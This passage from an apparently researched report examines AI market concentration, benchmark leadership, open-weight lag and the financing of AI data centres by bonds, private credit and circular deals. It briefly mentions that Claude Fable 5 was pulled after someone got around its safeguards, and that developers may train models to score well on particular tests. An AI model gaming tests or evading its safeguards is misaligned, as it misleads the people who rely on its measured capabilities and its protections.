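| Chip design | Nvidia 83% (early 2026) | Stead and Hobbs | 6,890 |
| Chip making | TSMC 71% (late 2025) | TrendForce | 5,040 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% (late 2025) | Synergy Research Group | 1,410 |
| Models sold to businesses | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% (2025) | Menlo Ventures | 2,770 |
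| Chatbot websites | ChatGPT 65%, Gemini 21% (January 2026) | Similarweb | 4,670 |

Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, argue that because people take every question to one general-purpose chatbot, specialised models fail to find customers even when they are better at their speciality. They propose "routers", programs that send each question to the model best suited to it. If routers became common, a leading developer would have to compete for each question. Many of the researchers work for Martian, which develops routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

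### How long the leading model stays ahead

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped this index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls the count a sign that competition has become much fiercer.

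The lead moved between companies much less often than the count suggests. For example, o1-mini lost first place after 96 days to another OpenAI model, o1. On Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI led from September 2024 to June 2026 except for two periods of about three weeks each, when Google led with Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only differences too large to be noise.

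But OpenAI's lead was often very thin. In June 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points. A company with so small a lead can't charge much more than its rival for the same work. By that month, at least seven developers had passed the score that GPT-5 set in August 2025. Three were Chinese (Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai), and the others were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

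The lead also moved between companies later in 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led another index, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 61 points, followed by Fable 5 with 60, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 57, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Epoch AI's own index ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead on the Artificial Analysis index and lost it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

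Both indices have weaknesses. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes its tests, so a score of 65 in November does not mean the same as a 65 in June. Epoch AI's scores also shift slightly as it adds data. Epoch AI warns that developers can train models to do well on particular tests, which would make them look more capable than they are.

### Open-weight and foreign rivals

Open-weight models matter especially for this argument because their developers can't easily take them back once other people have copies. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading closed models. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. If the open model has to score strictly higher than the old leader, the lag is six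 months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

These estimates may understate the real gaps. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for public tests. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Epoch AI cannot score models that nobody outside the company has tested.

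In the earlier example of two firms that each spend $12 billion on training, the firms would recover about 70 percent of their costs if copies arrived after four months. This is only a rough guide, because many customers keep paying for the newest model after an older one becomes free.

Epoch AI finds that every leading AI model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese companies have stayed this close with a small share of the world's AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI estimates had fallen to just over 5 percent by the end of 2025. They have also produced many of the best open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's models.

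European developers have been further behind. The best known is Mistral, a French company. Its Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, scored about 121 on Epoch AI's index, while the original GPT-4, released 13 months earlier, scored 126. None of Mistral's later models has led the index.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, give two reasons why open models may not spread power widely: the best closed models may keep or extend their advantage, and using an open model profitably may take a lot of capital. Anyone can download Kimi, but serving a million customers with it would take a data centre full of chips, probably rented from a hyperscaler. Even so, open models give governments and large companies that fear dependence on one supplier a usable alternative, which limits what the leading firms can demand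 from them.

### Falling prices and the cost of the best

AI developers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021, and by March 2023 a more capable OpenAI model cost $2. Epoch AI used six tests to measure how fast the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year, and the other rates ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 per year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI is unsure whether they will last.

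Price per token can mislead, because newer reasoning models use many tokens on intermediate steps before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) therefore compares the cost of completing whole tests, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It finds an overall fall closer to tenfold than a thousandfold, which is still very steep.

Customers who want the best model have not seen prices fall in the same way. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, twice as much as the model it replaced at the top of Anthropic's range. It scored 5.7 percent higher on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported that on a set of business tasks it cost $3.48 per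 task, against $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and scored 12 points higher. In November, with Google and OpenAI close behind, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 for input and $40 for output. In the same week, Meta offered a model for simple, repetitive tasks at $0.10 per million tokens of input.

Falling prices don't by themselves show that firms are competing, because a monopolist whose costs fall by 90% will usually cut its prices too. Profit margins would be better evidence, because a firm securely shielded from competition charges much more than its running costs. If the best model sells for a hundred times the price of others, its maker may be shielded in this way, or the model may be much larger and cost much more to run.

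The cost of staying at the frontier has risen steeply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold each year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Some of that money goes to serving customers, who help pay for it, so not all of it is a barrier to newcomers. But a new company trying to match Anthropic's research would still need far more than the $130 million of computing that went into Gemini Ultra three years earlier.

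### Competitors that share suppliers

Leading AI developers compete with one another, but some depend on other companies for their computing. Of the five leading developers whose computing use Epoch AI estimates, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to hyperscalers, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, has large data centres of its own. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent almost all their computing. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google.

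Google is therefore both Anthropic's rival and one of its main suppliers. It could raise its prices, favour its own researchers when chips are scarce, or infer Anthropic's plans from its orders. But it has good reasons not to, because Anthropic is a very large customer and could move more of its work to Amazon.

The most detailed official study of these relationships is a staff report that the US Federal Trade Commission published in January 2025. The commission had used its legal powers to obtain documents from Microsoft and OpenAI, and from Anthropic and its partners Amazon and Google. The staff found three features that tied each developer to its cloud partner, though the details varied:

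- Equity: the cloud companies received a stake in the developer or a right to part of its revenue.
- Exclusivity: some contracts gave them a say in the developer's decisions, or limited where it could buy computing or sell its models.
- Spending commitments: the developer had to spend a large part of the money invested in it on the investor's own cloud services.

The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for a developer to change suppliers, and could leave other companies short of computing and engineers. The terms could also give the cloud companies technical and business information that their competitors don't have. The report described possible effects without measuring how often they occurred, and it did not find that anyone had broken the law. Some of the ties have since loosened. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when the commission began its study, but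 OpenAI now uses several providers.

Shared ownership also makes the concentration index less accurate, because the index treats every company as independent. On Menlo's figures for 2025, counting Google and Anthropic as one company would raise the index from about 2,770 to about 4,450. That would greatly overstate concentration, because Google owns a minority stake in Anthropic and the two compete hard for the same customers. The right number is somewhere in between, but nobody outside the companies can say where. The Pujo Committee had similar difficulty working out how much control came with a board seat.

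Britain's Competition and Markets Authority completed a larger investigation of cloud computing in July 2025 and found that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30 to 40 percent of British customers' spending on basic cloud infrastructure. Those shares put the index at 1,800 or more, well above Synergy's worldwide figure. Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider in a year, partly because of fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds. By contrast, the leader in business spending on language models lost almost half its share in two years. A hospital, for example, can try another company's model in an afternoon but may need years to move its records and software to another cloud.

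Frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. It puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip) and Anthropic at probably more than 1 million at the end of 2025. This works against the suppliers' power because owners of the remaining capacity could in principle rent some of it to a newcomer. But much of it already serves the owners' own products or other customers, and the newcomer would have to outbid them.

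### Models that only some customers can buy

Public rankings cover models that people outside the company can test, but developers increasingly sell their most capable systems only to selected customers. OpenAI only let approved security customers use GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to anyone with a paid subscription, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*).

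There are good safety reasons for restricting access to these systems, since a program that finds flaws in a browser can help criminals as well as the people who repair it. But the developer then decides which banks, laboratories and security firms get the better tool. Competitors also find it harder to imitate a model they can't buy, and the real gap may be longer than the measured four months. If the restrictions stay limited to a few dangerous specialities, the effect on the wider market should be small. It would be much larger if developers began to withhold their best general models, perhaps because those models were more valuable for the company's own research.

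### Could AI research turn a short lead into a long one?

AI that helps build better AI lets the leader pull away only if it speeds up the leader more than its rivals. Suppose a leader is two months ahead, and AI makes its research 50 percent faster and its rival's 20 percent faster. The leader then gains 0.3 months of ordinary progress every month, and after a year it is 5.6 months ahead. If both have equally good tools, both progress faster, but the gap stays at two months. As long as developers sell their best coding models to everyone, including people who work for rivals, the difference in speedup should remain modest.

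AI developers' own figures suggest that AI speeds up their work substantially, but people are poor judges of this. In an August 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers estimated, on average, that the company's Claude models made them about 50 percent more productive. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

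That result is out of date as a guide to current tools. METR started a second experiment later in 2025, but a growing number of programmers refused to do tasks without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. In February 2026 METR said that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but that it could not tell from its data by how much. Faster programming also may not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers may spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips.

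Progress in the models themselves is a more direct test. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index has risen roughly in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. If AI had already begun to speed up AI research dramatically, the line would probably have curved upwards by September 2026. The test could miss a smaller effect, since the index's units are somewhat arbitrary and progress might have slowed without help from AI. The open-weight gap did widen from three months to four, as one would expect if the leaders were pulling away, but a change that small could easily be chance. So far the evidence suggests that AI is useful for programming, but it doesn't show one developer pulling away from its competitors. Developers may have better models in internal use than the ones in the index, and a runaway lead would probably start with those.

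### What market shares cannot show about political power

The concentration index does not measure political influence. A firm with 83 percent of a market may have less say over the rules it works under than a much smaller firm that a ministry cannot do without. Companies that compete for customers may also lobby together against a tax that would hurt them all, so competition can leave an industry's political influence intact.

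A firm can lead the AI market and still lack the political power to keep its model on sale when the government objects. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had just taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Three days after its release, the US government forced Anthropic to make it unavailable because somebody had found a way around its safeguards, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

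## Financing records: how financiers are tied to AI firms

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, which shows why leading AI firms need outside funding. The second step of the claim is that financiers now have so much money at stake in these firms that the firms' failure would be intolerable. Testing this requires knowing who has lent or promised money, on what terms, and who would lose if AI earned less than expected.

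Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their data centres out of profits. Their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, is now shrinking, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. Analysts' forecasts of capital spending by the five largest in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to more than $1 trillion by July 2026. Firms can raise money by selling new shares, as Alphabet did in the second quarter of 2026 when it raised just under $85 billion, but they are also borrowing heavily.

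### Bonds, bank loans and private credit

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company pays interest and returns the money on a fixed date, and bondholders have little say over its managers. Most hyperscalers can borrow cheaply this way because rating agencies think they are very unlikely to default. Hyperscalers owed 3 percent of outstanding US investment-grade debt (debt from companies with good ratings) at the end of 2025, but by early May 2026 they had issued over 15 percent of that year's new debt. Barclays expected them to raise $240 billion in this market in 2026. The six largest American banks usually raise $150 billion to $170 billion a year in comparable debt.

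Riskier companies sell high-yield bonds, which pay more interest. In the first half of 2026, AI companies accounted for 41 percent of new American high-yield borrowing that didn't replace old debt. Some of their lenders now have doubts. The cloud company CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded about 18 percent (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). At that rate, a company would pay $1.8 billion a year in interest on another $10 billion of debt.

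Bank loans usually come with more conditions. A bank may limit how much else the company can borrow, or require its income to stay above a certain multiple of its interest payments. If the company breaks a condition, the bank can demand new terms or its money back. But banks often pass such loans on. Faisal mentions reports that Citi and JPMorgan have been marketing portfolios of AI-related loans, and that the Spanish bank BBVA is considering a deal to transfer the risk of about €500 million of data-centre loans. These banks may be nervous about the loans, or may want to make room for new lending to the same industry.

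Private credit funds lend money from pension funds, insurers and, increasingly, wealthy individuals. They can agree terms quickly and keep a loan for years, which suits a developer building an unusual data centre. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI's share of private credit financing rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects these funds to provide about $700 billion for data centres between 2026 and 2028, according to newmoney's *AI*, a Greek press report. That is more than a third of the private credit industry's assets at the end of 2024, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB warns on private credit vulnerabilities* (2026) puts at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

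### Meta's Hyperion data centre

A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that owns an asset and carries the debt for it. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint venture to build Hyperion, a huge data-centre campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl took 80 percent of the venture and Meta kept 20 percent. A vehicle called Beignet Investor sold about $27 billion of bonds that mature in 2049, and the asset manager PIMCO bought most of them. The arrangement works roughly like this:

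1. Investors buy the bonds, and the money pays for the buildings and their power and cooling equipment.
2. Meta rents the whole campus, and its rent covers the payments to bondholders.
3. Meta can leave after four years or renew the lease.
4. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

The last of these promises is a residual-value guarantee. If the agreed amount is $25 billion and the campus would sell for only $15 billion when Meta leaves, Meta owes the venture the $10 billion difference, subject to the cap. The bondholders therefore depend on Meta almost as much as if they had lent to it directly. Yet Meta's balance sheet does not include the $27 billion, because Meta owns a minority of the venture and judges that it doesn't control the decisions that most affect the venture's finances.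 A short first lease also reduces the rent Meta must report as a liability. In return, the bonds pay roughly one percentage point more interest than Meta's own bonds.

The bonds rose in price soon after the sale, and Meta has since set out to expand the campus. The first leases are not due to begin until 2029, so the guarantee remains untested. Blue Owl's funds own most of the venture, but Meta manages the construction and is the only tenant. Owning the building gives the funds no influence over which models Meta trains there or what it does with them.

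*Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". According to the study, private credit funds and insurers supply much of the money, while banks give the vehicles credit lines. If a vehicle cannot renew its debt, the trouble could spread to the banks through those credit lines and to the technology company through its guarantee.

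### A circular deal in both firms' accounts

Circular financing is easiest to follow with invented figures. A chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer. The developer spends the whole $10 billion on the chip maker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. On the day of delivery, before tax, the two firms' accounts have changed as follows:

| Billions of dollars | Chip maker | Developer |
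|---|---|---|
| Cash paid or received for shares | −10 | +10 |
| Cash paid or received for chips | +10 | −10 |
| Cost of making the chips | −3 | 0 |
| Change in cash | −3 | 0 |
| Revenue | 10 | 0 |
| Profit | 7 | 0 |
| New asset | Shares worth 10 | Chips worth 10 |

The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, although it has $3 billion less cash than before and nobody outside the deal has bought anything. If investors expect that profit every year and value the company at 25 times its earnings, the deal adds $175 billion to its market value. The developer reports no loss yet, but if the chips last five years, it will record $2 billion of depreciation a year and need paying customers to cover it.

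Suppose the developer earns $3 billion a year from the chips after running costs, or $15 billion over five years. The shares keep their value, and the deal was an early investment in a good customer. If customers don't come and the developer fails, the chip maker writes off its $10 billion of shares. Its total profit of $7 billion becomes a loss of $3 billion, which is what the chips cost to make. That direct loss is modest, but shareholders who paid for 25 years of such profits could lose far more.

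Lenders face more danger if the developer uses the first order to raise money for a second. A private credit fund might see a famous investor and a full data centre, and lend another $10 billion for more chips. The chip maker then collects $7 billion of profit in cash, and the fund bears most of the loss if customers stay away.

Accounting rules offer some protection against inflated sales. If the chip maker paid more for the shares than they were worth, the excess counts as a discount on the chips and reduces the chip maker's revenue. But shares in a private company are hard to value, especially when the chip maker's own purchase helped set the price.

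### Nvidia's deal with OpenAI

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI put into service at least 10 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. If the investment came to $10 billion for each gigawatt, Nvidia would have paid for less than a third of its own sales. Others, probably lenders, would have had to provide the remaining $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

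The announcement was only a letter of intent. Nvidia told its shareholders two months later that it might never sign a final agreement, and it didn't sign one on those terms. In February 2026 it agreed instead to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares as part of a larger round, in which Amazon committed $50 billion and SoftBank $30 billion. Huang said soon afterwards that a $100 billion investment would probably not happen. OpenAI buys many Nvidia chips, so some of the money can still return to Nvidia. But counting the original announcement as an obligation would have overstated Nvidia's commitment by $70 billion.

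Nvidia has also begun to guarantee other companies' obligations. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) describes fears of a "Bank of Nvidia" that underpins circular financing by backstopping weaker companies. Nvidia's largest guarantee covers up to $105 billion at a data-centre campus in Ohio, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026), from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or stopped paying rent, and the guarantee shrinks over 20 years. A tenant is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, and Nvidia's sales would probably be falling at the same time, so a guarantee from an insurer with no stake in AI would protect lenders better.

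### What the trillions count

Several institutions have tried to add up these promises, and their totals range from $1.65 trillion to more than $4 trillion. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* reports the lowest total, $1.65 trillion, from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) reports the total from Moody's, the rating agency. The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) explains the Federal Reserve's total.

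| Who counted, in 2026 | Companies | What the total includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, July | Five | Commitments off the balance sheet | $1.65 trillion |
| Moody's, September | Five | Leases, purchase commitments and guarantees off the balance sheet | $2.8 trillion |
| Federal Reserve, November | Seven, including Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts and residual-value guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
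| Bank of England, November | The hyperscalers | Debt already issued, plus leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities | Just over $4 trillion |

In a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed amount of electricity, chips or computing whether or not it uses them. Moody's counted $350 billion of these commitments in 2023, and its count rose eightfold in about three years. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt.

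The totals are nevertheless easy to misread as debts that will all fall due. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Federal Reserve's figure from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it consists of their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies make up about 4 percent, or roughly $120 billion, and the Ohio guarantee could account for most of that amount. The Federal Reserve also adds up future payments without discounting them, although a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. A lease of $10 billion a year for 15 years counts as $150 billion, but at 6 percent interest it is worth about $97 billion today. A company that pays rent also gets the use of a data centre, which has some value even in a bad year.

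EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) stresses that the Bank's larger total, $4 trillion, measures potential exposure rather than losses. The total combines bonds that a company certainly owes with guarantees that it may never have to honour. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of the world's investment-grade issues. With chip makers and data-centre operators included, AI companies borrow more in a year than the British government.

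### How losses could spread

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that it makes trouble in one market more likely to reach others. One reason is that lenders may not know how much they have at stake. An insurer might own a hyperscaler's shares, some of its bonds, part of a special-purpose vehicle, and a stake in a private credit fund that has lent to the same data centre. These look like four separate investments in normal times, but all four could lose value together.

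Forced selling could also spread losses. If AI shares fall, investors who bought them with borrowed money may have to sell government bonds to repay their loans. A default by one data-centre company could also make lenders wary of every similar project. According to Bloomberg, the Bank of England has noticed that some private credit funds are already choosing their AI deals more carefully. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank said that even without a crash, borrowing on this scale may be pushing up interest rates for households and governments.

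The risk is greater when loans outlast the value of their collateral. Most AI debt so far has had terms of more than ten years and paid for buildings, which keep some of their value. But AI chips alone may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years, according to an estimate the Bank of England cited in July. Chips can become outdated quickly, so the collateral for a ten-year loan may be nearly worthless after five years.

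A partial test came in November, when companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank found that the effect on other markets had been limited. It judged British banks resilient and on the same day proposed to lower some lenders' capital requirements, which suggests it didn't expect an imminent collapse. In July the Bank had examined a much worse scenario, in which American shares fall by 45 percent over six quarters and British output falls by 2.2 percentage points. That shock is milder than those British banks had already withstood in stress tests. But government bond markets kept working in the scenario, and the Bank warned that the consequences could be worse if they didn't. The Bank's job is to protect the British financial system, so its reassurance doesn't extend to American insurers or private credit funds.

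Private credit is harder to judge. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, notes that the industry has never been through a long downturn at its present size. Its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) covers lending to companies of every kind, not only AI firms. Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026) reports rising defaults on some broad measures and deeper links with banks. According to The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across $2T private credit market*, supervisors struggle to measure banks' exposure, the funds' own borrowing and insurers' role.

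The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2025 found that many American and European banks had lent or committed more than the value of their core capital to investment funds and other nonbank financiers. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would take about 0.4 percentage points off world growth that year. Voters would notice such a slowdown, but it would be far from a collapse.

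These findings support a limited version of step two. Financiers are heavily exposed to AI, and the exposure is growing quickly, but no regulator has shown that the failure of one AI developer would bring down the financial system. The strongest hyperscalers may even protect other lenders by taking losses themselves. The Irish Times quotes the Federal Reserve's view that the largest technology firms "may absorb losses".

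### OpenAI and the federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal backstop while describing how banks and private investors could pay for the company's data centres. Public backing would have made the loans cheaper. Within hours she wrote that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a federal guarantee. The next day its head, Sam Altman, said that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that other developers would replace any that failed.

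A letter that OpenAI had sent the White House on 27 October complicates the retraction. In it, the company asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers, and proposed grants, loans or loan guarantees for makers of equipment such as transformers. Altman distinguished support for American manufacturing from a guarantee of OpenAI's own data centres. The two are different, but cheaper equipment would also have helped OpenAI. The company wanted public money in its supply chain, but in 2025 a direct guarantee was unpopular enough that it retreated in a day.

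Sacks's argument that a failed developer is replaceable fits the market data, since several companies have models of nearly the same quality. It would be less convincing if they all failed together. Banks in 2008 were also especially vulnerable because depositors and short-term lenders could demand their money immediately. A holder of a hyperscaler's 30-year bond can sell it to another investor but cannot demand early repayment. Losses on AI would therefore probably spread more slowly, which would give a government time to let a company go through bankruptcy while its data centres kept running. Private credit funds that let investors withdraw are more fragile, and the Bank of England noted in July that some had begun to limit withdrawals.

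Investors expect AI to raise economic growth, which would make public debts easier to repay. If a crash made them lose faith in AI, they might also demand higher interest from heavily indebted governments. Those governments would then have a stronger motive to support the industry but less money to do it with. The Bank of England warned in November that rising public debt already reduces governments' capacity to respond to shocks.

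### What financiers can ask for

A lender with billions in unfinished data centres has reason to oppose a law that would delay them, even if the borrower doesn't object. Private credit firms do lobby, but their best-documented lobbying has been for their own business. They wanted access to American retirement savings, and in August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to make it easier for workplace retirement plans to hold private assets. If those plans invest in AI debt, more voters will have savings at risk in the industry, and a government may find it harder to let a borrower fail. This is a plausible route to political influence, but it isn't evidence that lenders have lobbied on behalf of AI developers.

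Joint ventures tie financiers and AI firms more closely. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, formed one with Microsoft and others in 2024 to invest in data centres and their power supply. Nvidia and xAI joined in 2025, and that October the group agreed to buy the data-centre company Aligned for about $40 billion. The venture gives Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI an interest in the same data centres, even though they compete in some markets.

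In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also set up ventures with private equity firms, which buy companies to run them more profitably. Anthropic's partners include Blackstone. The ventures help businesses install the developers' models. A private equity firm may own a hundred companies, from dental practices to software makers. If it earns money when those companies choose one developer's model, it has a reason to recommend that model even when another is better. But it also loses money if its companies overpay, and they can usually switch models without much difficulty.

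No published evidence seems to show a bank deciding what an AI developer builds, what it charges or what it asks of a government. The clearest case of a financier changing a developer's behaviour involves SoftBank, which is a technology investor despite its name. In 2025, SoftBank and its partners agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but SoftBank could reduce the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as a more conventional for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change in October. The condition gave OpenAI a strong reason to hurry, though its managers already wanted to restructure, and the attorneys general of two states influenced the final form.

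### Founders who outvote their shareholders

J. P. Morgan's partners could watch over the companies they financed from seats on the board. Shareholders in some of the largest AI firms have much less control, because the founders own special shares with ten votes each. If ordinary shares have one vote, a founder with a fraction x of all the shares holds this fraction of the votes:

10x / (10x + 1 − x)

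If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs just over 1/11 of the shares, about 9 percent, to win every vote. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 percent of Meta and controls about 60 percent of its votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet. Outside shareholders at Meta have repeatedly supported a change to one vote per share, and Zuckerberg has outvoted them each time.

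People who own Meta's shares through a pension fund therefore bear most of the losses if its AI spending fails, but they cannot stop the spending. They can sell their shares, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive for Meta to raise money or pay staff in shares. This pressure is weak while Meta has plenty of cash and grows stronger once it needs to borrow.

Founders don't have such control at every AI firm. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia give each ordinary share one vote. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and at Anthropic a trust whose members own no shares can choose most of the board. Both arrangements are supposed to stop investors from putting profit above the public interest. They also leave some large investors with little formal power. Court documents reported in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights or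 board seats.

This evidence fits the claim about power concentration better than the claim about an alliance with finance. A few people can commit enormous sums of other people's money to AI, but most of them are founders and managers. The financiers who back them seem to go along with their decisions more than help make them.

### Creditors who can refuse

Debt can also weaken an AI firm's power, because a firm that loses money each month has to keep finding funders and may have to accept their terms. In December 2025, Blue Owl declined to fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned for OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that lenders had pushed for stricter terms because they were worried about Oracle's debts. Oracle replied that the project's developer had chosen another partner.

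OpenAI has adjusted its plans too. Altman said in November 2025 that its commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, the company was telling investors to expect around $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The figures cover different periods, so they don't show the exact size of any cut, but they suggest that even the best-known developer cannot assume unlimited credit.

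Competition among financiers limits what any of them can demand. At the time of the money trust, companies had about six banks to choose from for a large issue. Hyperscalers have issued bonds in nine currencies this year, according to Bloomberg, and also raise money from banks, private credit funds, insurers and suppliers. Thousands of bondholders around the world would struggle to agree on a political programme. But they all want to be repaid, so they may welcome the same subsidy without discussing it.

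A crash would shrink the firms' wealth as well as their plans. Much of the wealth that could buy political influence consists of shares in AI companies, which now make up about half the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In the Bank's scenario of a 45 percent fall, a founder with $200 billion in shares that followed the market would lose $90 billion. Such losses would reduce the power of the people the claim is about, and voters who had lost their savings would be unlikely to sympathize with them.

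### Who would be left after a crash

Firms that shrink may still end up with a larger share of the remaining market. Telephone companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cable, and many went bankrupt when demand fell short. Investors paid $250 million for a majority of Global Crossing, which had listed assets of more than $22 billion. WorldCom came out of bankruptcy as MCI, and Verizon bought it in 2006. The crash left fewer telephone companies, but the cables stayed in the ground, and the cheap capacity helped new internet companies grow.

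Suppose five AI firms have equal shares of a market and a crash ruins two of them. If the other three split their customers and data centres equally, the concentration index rises from 2,000 to about 3,330, even without a taxpayer bailout. Hyperscalers with strong cash flow would be the natural buyers, since they already rent many of the data centres and know how to run them. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic might lose their independence to the companies that supply their computing power. Antitrust authorities could block such purchases but would face pressure to approve them if the alternative was closure.

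A rescue could further strengthen the largest AI firms if it kept them in business and let smaller rivals fail, as the rescues of 2008 did for some banks. It could work through credit markets, without a bailout of any named company. In March 2020, as the pandemic froze credit markets, the Federal Reserve announced it would buy corporate bonds, and lenders regained confidence almost at once. Boeing had asked for $60 billion of public support for the aerospace industry, but a few weeks later it borrowed $25 billion from private investors. It then said it no longer needed government aid, and so avoided giving the Treasury a stake in the company.

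## Contracts, ownership stakes and disputes between governments and AI firms

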